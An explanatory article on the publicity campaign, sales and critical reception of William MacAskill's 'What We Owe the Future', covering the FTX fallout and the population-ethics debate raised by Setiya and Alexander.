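# The public launch and critical reception of "What We Owe the Future"

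## The book and the campaign to promote it

*What We Owe the Future* is a book of moral philosophy for general readers by William MacAskill, a philosopher at the University of Oxford. Basic Books published it in the United States on 16 August 2022, and it came out in Britain on 1 September. MacAskill uses it to defend longtermism, the view that making the long-term future go better is among the most important moral tasks of the present. He was already known as a co-founder of effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways of helping others, and of several of its organisations, including the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The book entered the New York Times bestseller list on its first week's sales, after a publicity campaign unusual for a philosopher. Some critics then treated the campaign as evidence against the book.

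### The argument in brief

MacAskill's case in *What We Owe the Future* has three steps: future people count morally, there could be very many of them, and people alive now can affect how their lives go. He supports the first by arguing that when a person lives makes no difference to their moral worth, just as most readers already accept that where they live makes none. He supports the second partly with a picture. *The Long, Long, Long Run*, a review in the journal *Democracy* by Reich and Manuali, a political scientist and a pre-doctoral fellow at Stanford, describes four pages of small stick figures, each standing for ten billion people. Ten figures represent everyone who has ever lived, and MacAskill estimates that future people could fill 20,000 pages.

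Few people would dispute the first two steps, so MacAskill gives most of his attention to the third. He argues that history is contingent, meaning that some large outcomes depended on what a small number of people did and could have gone differently. His main example is the end of slavery in the British Empire, which he credits to the abolitionists' moral campaign rather than to economic calculation. Reich and Manuali point out that contingency alone does not establish his conclusion, because a history full of accidents would also be contingent, but nobody could steer it. His argument also requires that deliberate action sometimes moves events in a direction the actors could foresee. Where the odds are poor, he appeals to expected value, roughly the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. By this measure, a small chance of saving an enormous future can outweigh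 a near-certain but modest benefit.

His practical proposals follow from asking which events could matter for that long. Several are existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Of these, he worries most about engineered pandemics and advanced AI. He also wants to prevent a collapse of civilisation short of extinction. He is fairly hopeful that survivors would rebuild, since libraries and much else would survive, but they would need fuel to industrialise again. This gives him an unusual extra reason for leaving fossil fuels in the ground.

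Another danger is stagnation, a long halt in technological and economic progress. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* describes this as a fear MacAskill shares with other longtermist writers. The worry is that a society that stalls after learning to make dangerous pathogens, but before learning to defend itself against them, stays exposed throughout the halt.

The last main danger is value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes entrenched for a very long time. MacAskill sees little reason to think that present values are the best available, so he would count almost any early lock-in as a loss, and he thinks AI could cause one. He therefore proposes improving values while they can still change. Before the book's publication, he told Publishers Weekly that acting on such distant concerns is like an expedition into unmapped country, in which travelers take the actions that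 look good in almost any terrain, keep routes open, and climb a hill now and then to see further.

### The pre-order drive

The campaign went public on 30 March 2022, four and a half months before the American release, when MacAskill asked readers of effective altruism's online forum to pre-order the book at once, saying this was probably the most valuable thing they could do for the launch. He said he wanted journalists and other influential people to talk about longtermism, and thought a place on the New York Times bestseller list would help greatly. He also hoped the book would do for future generations what *Animal Liberation*, Peter Singer's 1975 attack on the mistreatment of animals, had done for animals.

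The campaign encouraged early orders partly because the Times counts pre-orders as first-week sales, so months of orders count towards its bestseller list at once. Booksellers also rely partly on early demand to decide how many copies to stock and how prominently to display them. MacAskill feared that they would treat his book as just another philosophy title and buy very few copies. He had in mind Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book on the dangers of AI, which had run out at booksellers just as a post by Elon Musk was drawing attention to it. He also cited research from 2004 that put the increase in sales from making the list at 57 per cent for first-time authors and 13 or 14 per cent on average over a book's first year. The smaller figure was the relevant one for MacAskill, who had already published *Doing Good Better*.

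Buyers who sent in a receipt could win one of eight video calls with the author. Barnes & Noble offered a 25% discount until 22 April. MacAskill recommended the hardcover over the Kindle edition because it did more to get the book onto the bestseller list, and the team invited organisers of local and university groups to get in touch about orders of twenty copies or more. A second campaign, aimed at the general public, was due to start in mid-June.

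Abie Rohrig ran the campaign. In his launch-day post, MacAskill explained that Rohrig had joined after the book was written, to take charge of publicity, and thanked a long list of researchers and advisers who had together put in more work than he had. Rohrig also coordinated paid advertising. When a member of the movement passed on a friend's experience of the ads, Rohrig replied that the team was adjusting them as it went and trying not to bombard the same people. MacAskill posted links to different booksellers in different places, because a spread of retailers helps with bestseller lists.

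### What the coverage consisted of

By 23 September 2022 one sympathetic reader had counted 21 podcast appearances, 32 articles and 8 other items. The total included a New Yorker profile and a Time cover story, and Musk had endorsed the book on Twitter. The blogger Scott Alexander joked in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that if the point of a book is publicity, MacAskill is the greatest English writer since Shakespeare.

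The tally mixes very different things. Seven of the 32 articles are MacAskill's own text:

- essays drawn from the book for the New York Times, BBC Future, Foreign Affairs and the Atlantic;
- a piece on asteroid monitoring for Big Think;
- a Washington Post article with Tyler John;
- an extract in Wired.

An eighth piece is a reading list MacAskill chose for the website Five Books. The other 24 divide roughly into eight profiles or interviews, eight reviews, and eight reports or opinion pieces about him and his movement. So in about a quarter of the printed coverage MacAskill made his case in his own words, and in another quarter he was the main person talking. The podcasts were mostly long conversations with him, and one of the podcasts belongs to 80,000 Hours. Even the "other" items include the publisher's page for the book.

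The coverage also varied in how independent it was of the campaign. The podcast host Ezra Klein interviewed MacAskill at length, and his praise appears at the top of the publisher's page, Basic Books' *What We Owe the Future* (2022). The writer A. J. Jacobs, whom MacAskill thanked for help with storytelling, wrote one of the endorsements that Publishers Weekly printed between the answers in its interview. Such ties are common in publishing, but they make the count of 61 items a much better measure of how well the campaign placed its author than of what disinterested readers thought. The compiler also at first missed a severely critical essay that Salon ran four days after publication, and added it only when another reader pointed it out.

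### Rank, sales and bulk orders

The book debuted at number 7 on the hardcover non-fiction list of 4 September, which covers sales in the week to 20 August, according to LibraryAware's *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2022). The Times's one-line description presented it as advice on ensuring that civilisation would rebound after a collapse, but only about one chapter in ten covers roughly that subject. The book fell to number 10 the next week, according to The Bestseller Observatory's *Hardcover Nonfiction* (2022), and to number 12 the week after, according to LibraryAware's copy of the list. Basic Books has since sold it as "An Instant New York Times Bestseller".

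The Times printed a dagger beside the book's debut listing to indicate that some retailers had reported bulk orders. Members of the movement asked on the forum how much of the success came from their own organisations buying copies to give away. Rohrig answered that a couple of events had involved large purchases for the audience, and that several university groups had ordered copies in early summer for their autumn reading groups. He said the purpose was to persuade the publisher to print enough copies. Basic Books had planned a print run typical for philosophy, and a reprint can take more than a month. He wrote that such purchases were a minority of sales overall. One reader asked whether that meant just under half or something like one per cent, and Rohrig's statement is consistent with either.

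Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2022), using counts from the sales tracker NPD BookScan, lists sales of 2,597 copies of *What We Owe the Future* for the week ending 27 August and 14,013 for the year to date. By subtraction, about 11,400 copies had sold by 20 August, presumably nearly all of them pre-orders and launch-week purchases. Weekly sales then fell by more than three quarters. Jared Kushner's White House memoir sold 46,368 copies in the week ending 27 August.

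With 11,400 copies sold in its launch week, the book should have come second on the BookScan chart, but Publishers Weekly does not list it among the top 25, where the last title sold 2,062 copies. The Times ranked it one place below Rinker Buck's *Life on the Mississippi*, which sold 3,057 copies that week according to BookScan. Both results could be explained by the compilers discounting a large part of the total as bulk buying, or by many early copies reaching the running total by some other route. The Times does not publish its formula. The figures give some reason to doubt "a minority" but do not refute it. They also show that sales were strong in the opening week and modest in the next.

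### The ten-million-dollar claim

The best-known figure about the campaign, a promotional budget of roughly $10 million, is also the least well supported. Torres (2022) gave it in *What "longtermism" gets wrong about climate change*, an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Émile Torres is a philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction, and longtermism's most persistent critic. When members of the movement tried to trace the figure, they found no source except Torres. In another article, Torres cited an unnamed person with direct knowledge, who said that MacAskill had hired several public relations firms, one of them at $12,000 a month, and that his team had "floated" a ceiling of $10 million, partly thanks to money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

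The $10 million figure is unconfirmed. Someone floated it as a ceiling, which does not show that anyone budgeted or spent that much. The only concrete price, a firm's retainer, does not support the figure either, since $10 million would keep about seventy firms on that retainer for a year. Advertising and free copies would add to the cost, but nothing public suggests a total near $10 million.

The grants on record are far smaller. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Moskovitz and his wife, recommended $80,500 for an essay contest about the book, along with marketing and the distribution of copies. Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation USA — Support for What We Owe The Future* lists a further $75,617, dated March 2023, to reimburse student organisers who bought copies for reading groups and club events; a separate grant did the same in Britain. The two known sums come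 to about $156,000. This is only a minimum for promotional spending, because the grants paid for activity around the book and not for the main publicity. Still, Open Philanthropy had recommended only $38,350 to promote *The Precipice*, the 2020 book on existential risk by MacAskill's colleague Toby Ord.

### A milder view than the author's own

A more serious complaint, beyond money and rankings, was that the view being promoted was not quite the one MacAskill held. Torres (2022), in *Selling "longtermism"*, an essay published in Salon on 10 September, based this charge on a 2019 forum post in which MacAskill considered how to define "longtermism". It could mean a particular concern with making the long run go well, or the view that long-run outcomes are what we should be most concerned about. The second definition is close to what philosophers now call strong longtermism, the more demanding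 view that effects on the far future matter most in many of our most important decisions. MacAskill wrote that he was more sympathetic to the second idea and thought it probably right. He nonetheless used "longtermism" for the first, because it was "intuitively attractive to a significant proportion of the wider public", including policymakers and business leaders, and because the movement would get most of what it wanted if the public accepted that much.

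Torres also points out that the book leaves out estimates of how many digital people, conscious beings living in simulated worlds, could exist. In a 2021 paper, MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves estimated that the Milky Way could hold some 10^45 of them. Numbers like that greatly strengthen the case for longtermism. Asked about the omission on Reddit, MacAskill said that the topic was really important and that he had run out of space. Torres guesses that the real reason was fear of sounding bizarre. The publicity did not avoid digital beings altogether, since the blurb invited readers to prepare for a planet whose most sophisticated beings are digital. But the blurb was referring to AI that outthinks people, which is a more familiar idea than a galaxy full of simulated people.

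Reich and Manuali frame the charge as a dilemma. If MacAskill means only that future people matter significantly, they argue, he is repeating common sense, and nobody needs a new ethical doctrine to worry about pandemics or runaway AI, which threaten people alive today. If he means strong longtermism, the consequences are radical and he should argue for them openly. They quote a 2019 draft in which Greaves and MacAskill wrote that a first assessment of an action can often ignore its effects over the first hundred or even thousand years: "Short-run effects act as little more than tie-breakers." Greaves and MacAskill later cut the passage, and MacAskill told a reporter that they had feared it would mislead readers. Reich and Manuali argue that, on the strong view, donors lose most of their reason to buy bed nets against malaria. They conclude that MacAskill chose the milder version out of concern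 for the brand, a choice they call neither forthright nor respectable. They grant that he has drawn useful attention to neglected dangers.

Torres's claim that strong longtermism was "hidden" is too strong. By Torres's own account, an appendix to the book distinguishes strong from weak longtermism and identifies which one the book defends. MacAskill's launch-day post also described the subject as longtermism "in its 'weak' form", and the 2019 post was public from the start. Torres was not neutral, either. In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, a defender of the view had already accused Torres of misportraying it in earlier essays.

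Arguing for the milder thesis can also be defended on principle, because a philosopher may believe a bold claim but argue in public for a weaker one that needs fewer contested premises. To accept that the long-term future is one key priority, a reader does not have to maximise total well-being, treat present suffering as a tie-breaker, or have any view about simulated people. Someone who puts special duties to family first can accept it, and so can someone who thinks justice matters more than welfare. Arguing from shared ground is ordinary practice in moral philosophy, and it is dishonest only if the conclusion doesn't follow or the author pretends to believe nothing more. MacAskill also wrote in his launch-day post that the main chapters answered people who think it crazy to suppose that anyone can improve the long-term future at all, and that ranking the priorities would have taken several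 more books.

This defence also weakens the first horn of the dilemma. Nearly everyone agrees that future people matter, but that does not mean governments or donors act accordingly. MacAskill argues that we should do much more for future people, and common sense has not settled how much we should do.

It works less well for how he presented the view to buyers. When Publishers Weekly asked him whether longtermism means sacrificing the needs of the present, he answered "No" and gave pandemic prevention as an example of something that serves both present and future. That answer is fair for the weak thesis and his example, but not for the stronger thesis, which he had called probably right three years earlier, because a donor with a fixed sum has to choose between bed nets and AI research. A reader who joined the movement because of that answer would have had to find the appendix or the forum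 to learn that its best-known advocate leaned towards a view that often does mean sacrificing present needs.

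## The New Yorker profile, the Time cover and Elon Musk's endorsement

Gideon Lewis-Kraus's New Yorker profile, the most searching article of the launch, also repeatedly raises the suspicion that MacAskill believes more than he tells the public. It went online on 8 August 2022, eight days before the book's American release. Elon Musk had recommended the book on Twitter on 2 August, and Naina Bajekal's cover story for Time appeared on 10 August. All three were successes for the campaign. Then, in November, the crypto exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, appears in both articles as a major funder of effective altruism, and MacAskill had put him in touch with Musk.

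### The New Yorker profile

Lewis-Kraus had months to report the profile and close access to MacAskill. He spent a week in Oxford in the spring of 2022, and MacAskill took him swimming in a frigid lake. *Do Better* (Lewis-Kraus, 2022), as the profile was titled in print, reports that MacAskill credits his moral awakening to an undergraduate seminar at Cambridge. The website ran it as *The Reluctant Prophet of Effective Altruism* (2022), with a subheading saying that MacAskill's movement had set out to help the global poor, but that his followers now fretted about runaway AI and had perhaps lost their way.

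Much of Lewis-Kraus's unease concerns money, which he wrote no longer seemed an object. The movement was spending more and more on its own growth. A few thousand dollars spent on finding a recruit could be justified if that person might turn out to be the next Bankman-Fried, and a high enough price on an hour of a member's work could justify paying for a student group's laundry. Lewis-Kraus saw a similarity to multilevel marketing, in which recruits are valuable mainly for the further recruits they bring. Josh Morrison, who had founded a pandemic-response organisation, had written on the movement's forum: "The Ponzi-ishness of the whole thing doesn't quite sit well."

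Devin Kalish, a member who thought the profile careful and well researched, still listed objections to it in the forum discussion under TW123's *Cover story on EA in Time magazine* (2022). One was that Lewis-Kraus had left out the main argument for this spending, which is that many of the movement's causes are short of skilled people. If so, recruitment is part of the work and not just overhead. This is a good reply, but it does not solve the problem that the people estimating what a recruit is worth belong to the organisations that receive the money.

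The profile's sharpest remarks about funders come from Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where much of the thinking about existential risk began. She had co-written a paper criticising the field's "techno-utopian approach". By her account, which Torres quotes, senior scholars tried to stop its publication because they feared that criticism of central figures would cost them grants. Cremer complained to Lewis-Kraus that everyone was now in the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried had his base, and had to listen to three-hour podcasts with him because he had the money. She scoffed that because he was good at crypto, he apparently "must be good at public policy". Kalish replied that the podcast, made by 80,000 Hours, is about careers and usually runs for three hours, and that Bankman-Fried was by far the most successful person to have earned a fortune in order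 to give it away. This is an accurate account of the podcast, but it doesn't address Cremer's complaint about deference to a donor.

Dissident members told Lewis-Kraus that the leaders would say anything in public to maximise their impact. He thought some of this was paranoid, particularly the claims about secret documents and clandestine councils. But he did find a core group that controlled public messaging and had debated how to explain that climate change was probably less important than runaway AI without sounding like "denialists or jerks". Cremer had taken her complaints to MacAskill, the leader who had given her the most hope, and felt that he listened perfunctorily and did nothing. She later wrote on Twitter that talking to him had felt like talking to "the PR shopfront".

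Lewis-Kraus even wondered whether the swim in the lake was a calculated show of spontaneity. Nothing could dispel such a suspicion, since any sign of candour might be another tactic. One member objected that Lewis-Kraus had not treated a businessman this way in an earlier profile, who had as much reason to perform. MacAskill's 2019 post on how to define longtermism is much better evidence, because he wrote down his reasons there.

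Lewis-Kraus also found it convenient that a group of moral philosophers and computer scientists had concluded that they themselves were the people most likely to save humanity. He had heard almost nothing about Ukraine during his week in Oxford, and suggested that thinking about the end of the world might be a comfort when the news was so awful. Members of the movement disputed both points. One wrote that people call outsiders cranks for warning about a technology, but call its own practitioners grandiose for doing the same. Kalish knew members who had left the movement because their fear of AI had so badly damaged their mental health, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such thinking is a comfort. A convenient conclusion should be checked carefully, but its convenience isn't evidence about how likely an engineered pandemic is.

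Despite these doubts, the profile is not hostile. Lewis-Kraus wrote that members feel they are only deciding how to spend scarce money and time, which charities and governments mostly do "with perhaps one thought too few". The phrase reverses the philosopher Bernard Williams's famous remark that a man who stops to ask whether morality permits him to save his drowning wife rather than a stranger has had one thought too many. Most of the first readers on the movement's forum liked the piece, and several called it fair.

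### The Time cover story

Time put the words "How to Do More Good" on the cover of its double issue of 22–29 August, with an illustration by Peter Greenwood. The story inside is an introduction to effective altruism, though the philosopher Alice Crary has described it as a review of the book. *Want to Do More Good?* (Bajekal, 2022) gives the book only a few paragraphs and does not examine its arguments in detail. Most of the story is about the people who built the movement and how they live with its demands. Effective altruism was probably new to many readers. A student organiser who had polled passers-by outside a university dining hall reported that fewer than one in ten had heard of it.

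Bajekal, then an editor at Time, told readers about her own ties to effective altruism. She had come across career advice from 80,000 Hours as a student, and in 2014, when she got her first internship at the magazine, she signed the Giving What We Can pledge to donate at least 10 per cent of her income. She now gives about 15 per cent of her pre-tax income, mostly to charities that effective altruists recommend. Before she began reporting, she had never been to one of the movement's events or met a leading figure in it. Her sympathies show in the story, and the disclosure lets readers allow for them. MacAskill, sharing the story under its other title, *Inside the Growing Movement to Do the Most Good Possible* (2022), called it "beautiful, inspiring, and deeply emotionally resonant".

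Bajekal reported that foundations aligned with the movement made more than $600 million in publicly listed grants in 2021, about four times as much as five years earlier but still only 0.1 per cent of American giving. Open Philanthropy accounted for over $440 million of this. A third of its money went to global health and development and 28 per cent to longtermist work. Bankman-Fried's own foundation, the FTX Future Fund, had committed more than $130 million within four months of its launch in February 2022, mostly to longtermist causes. Bajekal put his fortune at $12.8 billion and Dustin Moskovitz's at $13.8 billion. She noted that their combined wealth far exceeded the endowments of the Ford Foundation ($16 billion) and the Rockefeller Foundation ($6.3 billion).

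She also included criticisms. Some members feared that the move towards existential risk would crowd out work on the urgent suffering that had led them to join. Others outside the movement thought it too comfortable with existing power structures. MacAskill replied that it does work on policy, and that well-off people can use the argument as an excuse for doing nothing themselves. The best of the objections comes from the philosopher Amia Srinivasan's 2015 review of MacAskill's first book. She wrote that effective altruism is radical if it demands the most good possible, but that every decent person already agrees with it if it asks only that people try to make things better. Reich and Manuali's dilemma about longtermism has the same form. Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy gave Bajekal a practical answer. The average American gives 2 per cent of disposable income and the movement asks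 for 10 per cent, which is more than ordinary decency requires but much less than the most a person could do.

MacAskill also told her that he lived on £26,000 a year, gave away the rest, and was donating the book's proceeds to the movement's funds. He called this "a legible demonstration" that he was in it because he cared. The donations are better evidence on Lewis-Kraus's question about sincerity than wild swimming is, because they cost him money.

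### Musk's ten words

Two weeks before the book's publication in the United States, MacAskill announced that it was open for pre-order, in a post that defined longtermism in one sentence and began a thread about the book. Musk (2022) shared the post and wrote only, "Worth reading. This is a close match for my philosophy." He may have seen an advance copy or only the thread, and "this" could refer to either. Either way, he was saying that the view resembled one he already held, but he didn't specify which parts. Benzinga reported the comment the same day in *Elon Musk Says This Upcoming Book Is 'Close Match' For His Philosophy*.

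Writers soon cited Musk's endorsement both as praise for the book and as grounds for criticizing longtermism. Bajekal listed Musk with the actor Stephen Fry among those who had praised the book. In September, Torres quoted the endorsement as proof that longtermists had spent years courting billionaires before they turned to the public. The technology critic Paris Marx based an essay on it, *Elon Musk's useful philosopher* (Marx, 2022), which argued that longtermism gives a moral and scholarly "makeover" to what Musk and Jeff Bezos want to do anyway, such as settling space. This is a weak argument against the book's thesis, because a rich man's approval does not make a claim about future people false, but it is stronger as a warning about who would use the idea and for what.

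In July, before Musk's post, MacAskill had conceded to Bajekal that people have misused the ideas of every moral movement. Colonisers used liberalism to justify atrocities, he said, and Stalin exploited Marx and Engels's concern for workers. This risk was partly why he wanted his own movement's leading members to keep strict giving pledges.

The Conversation, in an article that The Chronicle of Philanthropy republished in April 2023, called Musk's record of acting on the philosophy "choppy". In 2021 the head of the World Food Program asked Musk and Bezos for $6 billion. Musk offered to pay if the UN could prove that the sum would end world hunger. The agency replied that the money would not end hunger but would save an estimated 42 million people from starvation, and it produced a plan. The public record does not suggest that Musk donated to the agency. He gave a similar amount to his own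 foundation and then bought Twitter for about seven times as much.

This is a damaging comparison with effective altruism's original aim of helping the global poor, but Musk had endorsed a book about the long-term future, which is closer to his own concerns. He presents his rocket company, SpaceX, as insurance against extinction, and he drew attention to Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI as early as 2014. But The Conversation cites the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who warns that a race to colonise space could end in interplanetary totalitarianism. That would be a case of the value lock-in MacAskill wants to prevent, so he and Musk agree less about how to secure humanity's survival than about its importance.

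MacAskill and Musk had been in contact before the endorsement. On 29 March 2022, a month before MacAskill posted the announcement that Musk later shared, he texted Musk that his "colleague" Bankman-Fried had for some time been interested in buying Twitter and "making it better for the world". The messages became public in September, during the lawsuit over Musk's attempt to abandon the purchase. *Elon Musk seems to have ghosted an offer* (Bove, 2022) describes the exchange. Musk asked whether Bankman-Fried had "huge amounts of money". MacAskill replied that he was worth about $24 billion, could easily contribute between $1 billion and $3 billion, and might reach $15 billion with outside financing. When Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for him, MacAskill said he did and added that both men cared about making humanity's long-term future go well.

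Nothing came of it. Axios' *Inside Sam Bankman-Fried's flirtation with Elon Musk and Twitter* (2022) reports that Bankman-Fried told Musk he was no longer interested, while Bove's account suggests that Musk let the matter drop. The messages Bove reports show MacAskill lending his own credibility to Bankman-Fried less than five months before the book came out. They are about Twitter and not the book, so they are not evidence that MacAskill asked for the endorsement.

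### After the collapse of FTX

In October 2022 the launch still looked like a success. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* (2022) credited the book and the "flurry" of coverage with helping move longtermism from the fringes of effective altruism to its forefront. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. MacAskill, who had advised FTX's Future Fund, and four colleagues announced their resignation in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (2022).

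He published a longer response on Twitter the same night. In *A personal statement on FTX*, MacAskill (2022) judged it more likely than not that FTX's leaders had used customers' deposits to bail out Alameda, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. He wrote that effective altruists had stressed honesty and common-sense moral constraints for years, and that if Bankman-Fried had misused the money, he must have thought himself above them. As evidence, MacAskill reproduced passages arguing against the idea that the ends justify the means, including some from *What We Owe the Future*, published three months earlier. According to the New Statesman (2023), he also admitted that he had not heeded concerns that people could misuse his moral ideas, the same danger he had described to Bajekal in July.

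*The toxic ideology of longtermism* (Crary, 2023) calls the summer's coverage a "coming out party" and dates the change in public mood to mid-November. Details that had seemed incidental in August, such as Morrison's "Ponzi-ishness" and the remark about recruiting the next Bankman-Fried, now looked like warnings. The New Republic's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Moral Emptiness of Effective Altruism* returned to Cremer's complaint about his influence. Bajekal's comparison with Ford and Rockefeller no longer held, since Bankman-Fried had supplied 48 per cent of the combined fortune and Moskovitz's share alone was smaller than Ford's endowment. Crary also lists what the Future Fund had promised to bodies with ties to MacAskill: $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which he co-founded, $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which he advised, and roughly $7 million in fellowships, prizes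 and the like.

Lewis-Kraus returned to the subject in a second New Yorker article, written before prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried, for which he had obtained messages from a private Slack channel for senior figures in the movement. In July 2022 a contributor passed on a remark by someone in government who had come across Bankman-Fried in a criminal investigation. The contributor added that Bankman-Fried had a reputation in some circles for regularly breaking laws to make money and that this was "a major PR vulnerability", but had no data on how likely things were to get worse. In August, on the same channel, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours complained that the profile dwelt on personalities and ignored whether MacAskill's ideas were true, when "our great virtue is being right".

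Lewis-Kraus built his argument on that phrase. He wrote that leaders who cared only about ideas had in effect told Bankman-Fried that they might overlook his conduct as long as his ideals and money were in line with theirs. He conceded that effective altruism had not created Bankman-Fried and that the venture capitalists around him had made the same mistake. In his view, the leaders had behaved more or less normally but considered themselves exceptional. MacAskill insisted to Lewis-Kraus that the leaders had always emphasised integrity.

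Some members were angrier about the leak than about its contents. One reader offered a better defence, arguing that every prominent person attracts accusations, most of them vague, and that ignoring a vague one is unremarkable. This is persuasive about the fraud itself, because hearing a rumour of law-breaking is very different from knowing that customers' deposits were going to a trading firm. It is less persuasive about the contributor's wording, because the contributor wrote about a possible crime as a problem of reputation.

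A New York court convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and money laundering on 2 November 2023. The New Statesman then asked how much MacAskill had known and whether his big idea was fundamentally flawed. These questions need separate answers, because the fraud has no bearing on whether future people count morally or whether anyone can help them. It is, however, relevant to MacAskill's judgement of people, and therefore to how much donors should rely on him and his colleagues to decide where money for the future should go.

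Critics have usually discussed the book and FTX's bankruptcy together. *What We Owe the Past*, an essay on MacAskill in the journal *Logos*, opens with the bankruptcy and his text to Musk. MacAskill discussed FTX again in April 2024, on the podcasts of Sam Harris and Spencer Greenberg and in *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024). In 2026 he appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast for the sixth time, and Wiblin introduced him as the author of *What We Owe the Future* and a senior research fellow at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI.

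## Setiya and Alexander on whether more happy people make a better world

Kieran Setiya, a philosopher at MIT, and Scott Alexander each examined the book's moral argument in a long review in August 2022, three months before FTX collapsed. Setiya's appeared in the Boston Review and Alexander's on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Neither denies that future people matter, but both reject the claim that a world gets better simply by containing more happy people. That claim is MacAskill's main reason for thinking extinction is so much worse than any other disaster.

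### Neutrality and the total view

The dispute belongs to population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes that differ in who exists or how many people exist. The New York Review of Books credits Derek Parfit with launching the field in 1984, in *Reasons and Persons*. Schliesser (2023), in *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that*, quotes MacAskill as writing that no other area Parfit opened has shaped his worldview more than population ethics.

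Many people start from the intuition of neutrality, the view that adding a happy person to the world is in itself neither good nor bad. The philosopher Jan Narveson summarized it in the 1970s by saying that we want to make people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". Someone who holds this view can still think that a birth is wonderful for the parents and that it is wrong to create a child whose life will be nothing but pain. Hyde, in a journal review of the book, considers the non-existence of future people one of longtermism's main difficulties, because MacAskill has to explain why making happy people is good at all.

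The main rival to neutrality is the total view, on which one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being. A new happy life counts for as much as the same amount of well-being added to existing lives. *Population ethics* (Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill, 2023) lists the total view, the average view and person-affecting views among the most prominent theories. On a person-affecting view, roughly, an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody, which is a common reason for accepting neutrality.

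The total view implies the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. For example, ten billion people at 100 on some scale of well-being have a total of one trillion, so more than a trillion people at level 1 would be better. MacAskill doesn't think that implying this conclusion is a decisive reason to reject a theory, and he and 28 other philosophers signed a public statement to that effect.

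### Setiya's arithmetic

Setiya, in *The New Moral Mathematics*, supposes that humanity lasts another million years at a tenth of its present numbers. If each person lives for about a century, that makes 8 trillion more people. Cutting the risk of early extinction by 0.0001 per cent, or one in a million, would then save 8 million lives in expectation. Given a choice between that and saving a million people today, anyone who simply maximises expected well-being must let the million die. Setiya grants that effective altruists need not be utilitarians and that they respect people's rights, so he does not accuse them of being willing to kill for such odds. But they do use this kind of calculation to decide where charity should go.

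The calculation works only if a life that never begins is a loss on the same scale as a death. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the same cut in risk saves 8,000 expected lives, and saving a million people today is 125 times better. This is why Setiya writes that MacAskill's "moral revolution rests on contentious, counterintuitive claims" in population ethics. In *Neutrality and longtermism*, Steele quotes Setiya's verdict that if neutrality is right, "the longtermist's mathematics rest on a mistake".

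Setiya makes the same point with Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. City Journal reports that Setiya finds it natural to think that losing 99 per cent is almost as bad as losing everyone, whereas Parfit and MacAskill think extinction is far worse. With 8 billion people alive, the smaller war kills 7.92 billion and the larger kills 80 million more. If only deaths count, Setiya is plainly right. If the survivors would have recovered and had 8 trillion descendants, and those descendants count too, the difference between the two wars is about a thousand times as bad as the difference between peace and the smaller war.

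Setiya also objects to MacAskill's calm. In a passage that Belshaw reprints in *Population ethics*, Setiya notes that a study MacAskill commissioned found society would probably survive the smaller war, and comments drily that "the future trillions would be safe." (He is just as uneasy about the climate chapter.) The complaint is partly unfair, since someone can be horrified by 7.92 billion deaths and still think extinction worse. But anyone who accepts the thousandfold difference should spend far more to prevent the last 80 million deaths than the first 7.92 billion, and Setiya is right that most people would find this strange.

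He thinks extinction matters for more than the deaths it involves. Long Now Boston's *Longtermism at the Crossroads* (2022) summarises a talk he gave that December, in which he proposed that people should care about "the continuation of the human story" rather than the number of lives in it. He did not think survival alone would be enough, because humanity has unfinished business: injustice, ignorance, untapped creativity and an inhibited capacity for love. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* explains why a proposal of this kind is needed. Billions of people will die even if humanity carries on, many of them horribly. The difference is that others will survive them, and philosophers disagree about why that matters.

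Setiya's proposal is in tension with his own comparison, because humanity's story continues after a war that kills 99 per cent of people and ends after one that kills everyone. He can hold both views if the story has a large but limited value that does not grow with the number of people in it. Suppose its continuation is worth as much as a billion lives. A one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk then gains another 1,000 expected lives, for 9,000 in all, and saving a million people today is still much better. His answer to the example would change only if the story were worth at least about a trillion lives, so he does not need to know its exact value.

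### Whether MacAskill refutes neutrality

Wolfendale (2022), in *practical reasoning*, a critical thread on Twitter, sets out one of MacAskill's arguments against neutrality. A woman with a vitamin deficiency can have a child now, who will suffer from migraines. She can instead take supplements and later have a different child without migraines, or she can have no child. If adding a happy person is exactly neutral, having either child is as good as having none, so the two births are equally good. But she clearly ought to wait, so neutrality must be false.

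Setiya replies that neutrality means having a child with a good enough life is on a par with having none, so that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. He compares this to choosing a career. Being a philosopher is on a par with being a poet, and although a well-paid philosopher is better off than a badly paid one, both can be on a par with the poet. In the same way, both births can be on a par with childlessness while the healthy one is better. Alexander retells a related argument, in which an imagined illness grows milder until having the child is exactly neutral, so having a healthy child must be a positive good. This argument fails for the same reason, since on Setiya's view a wide range of lives is neutral, with no single point where the value crosses zero.

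Wolfendale's simpler answer is that the woman has a conditional obligation. If she has a child, she should have the healthy one, but this does not imply anything about whether she should have a child at all. He thinks MacAskill misses this because MacAskill treats every choice as picking from a single ranking of outcomes.

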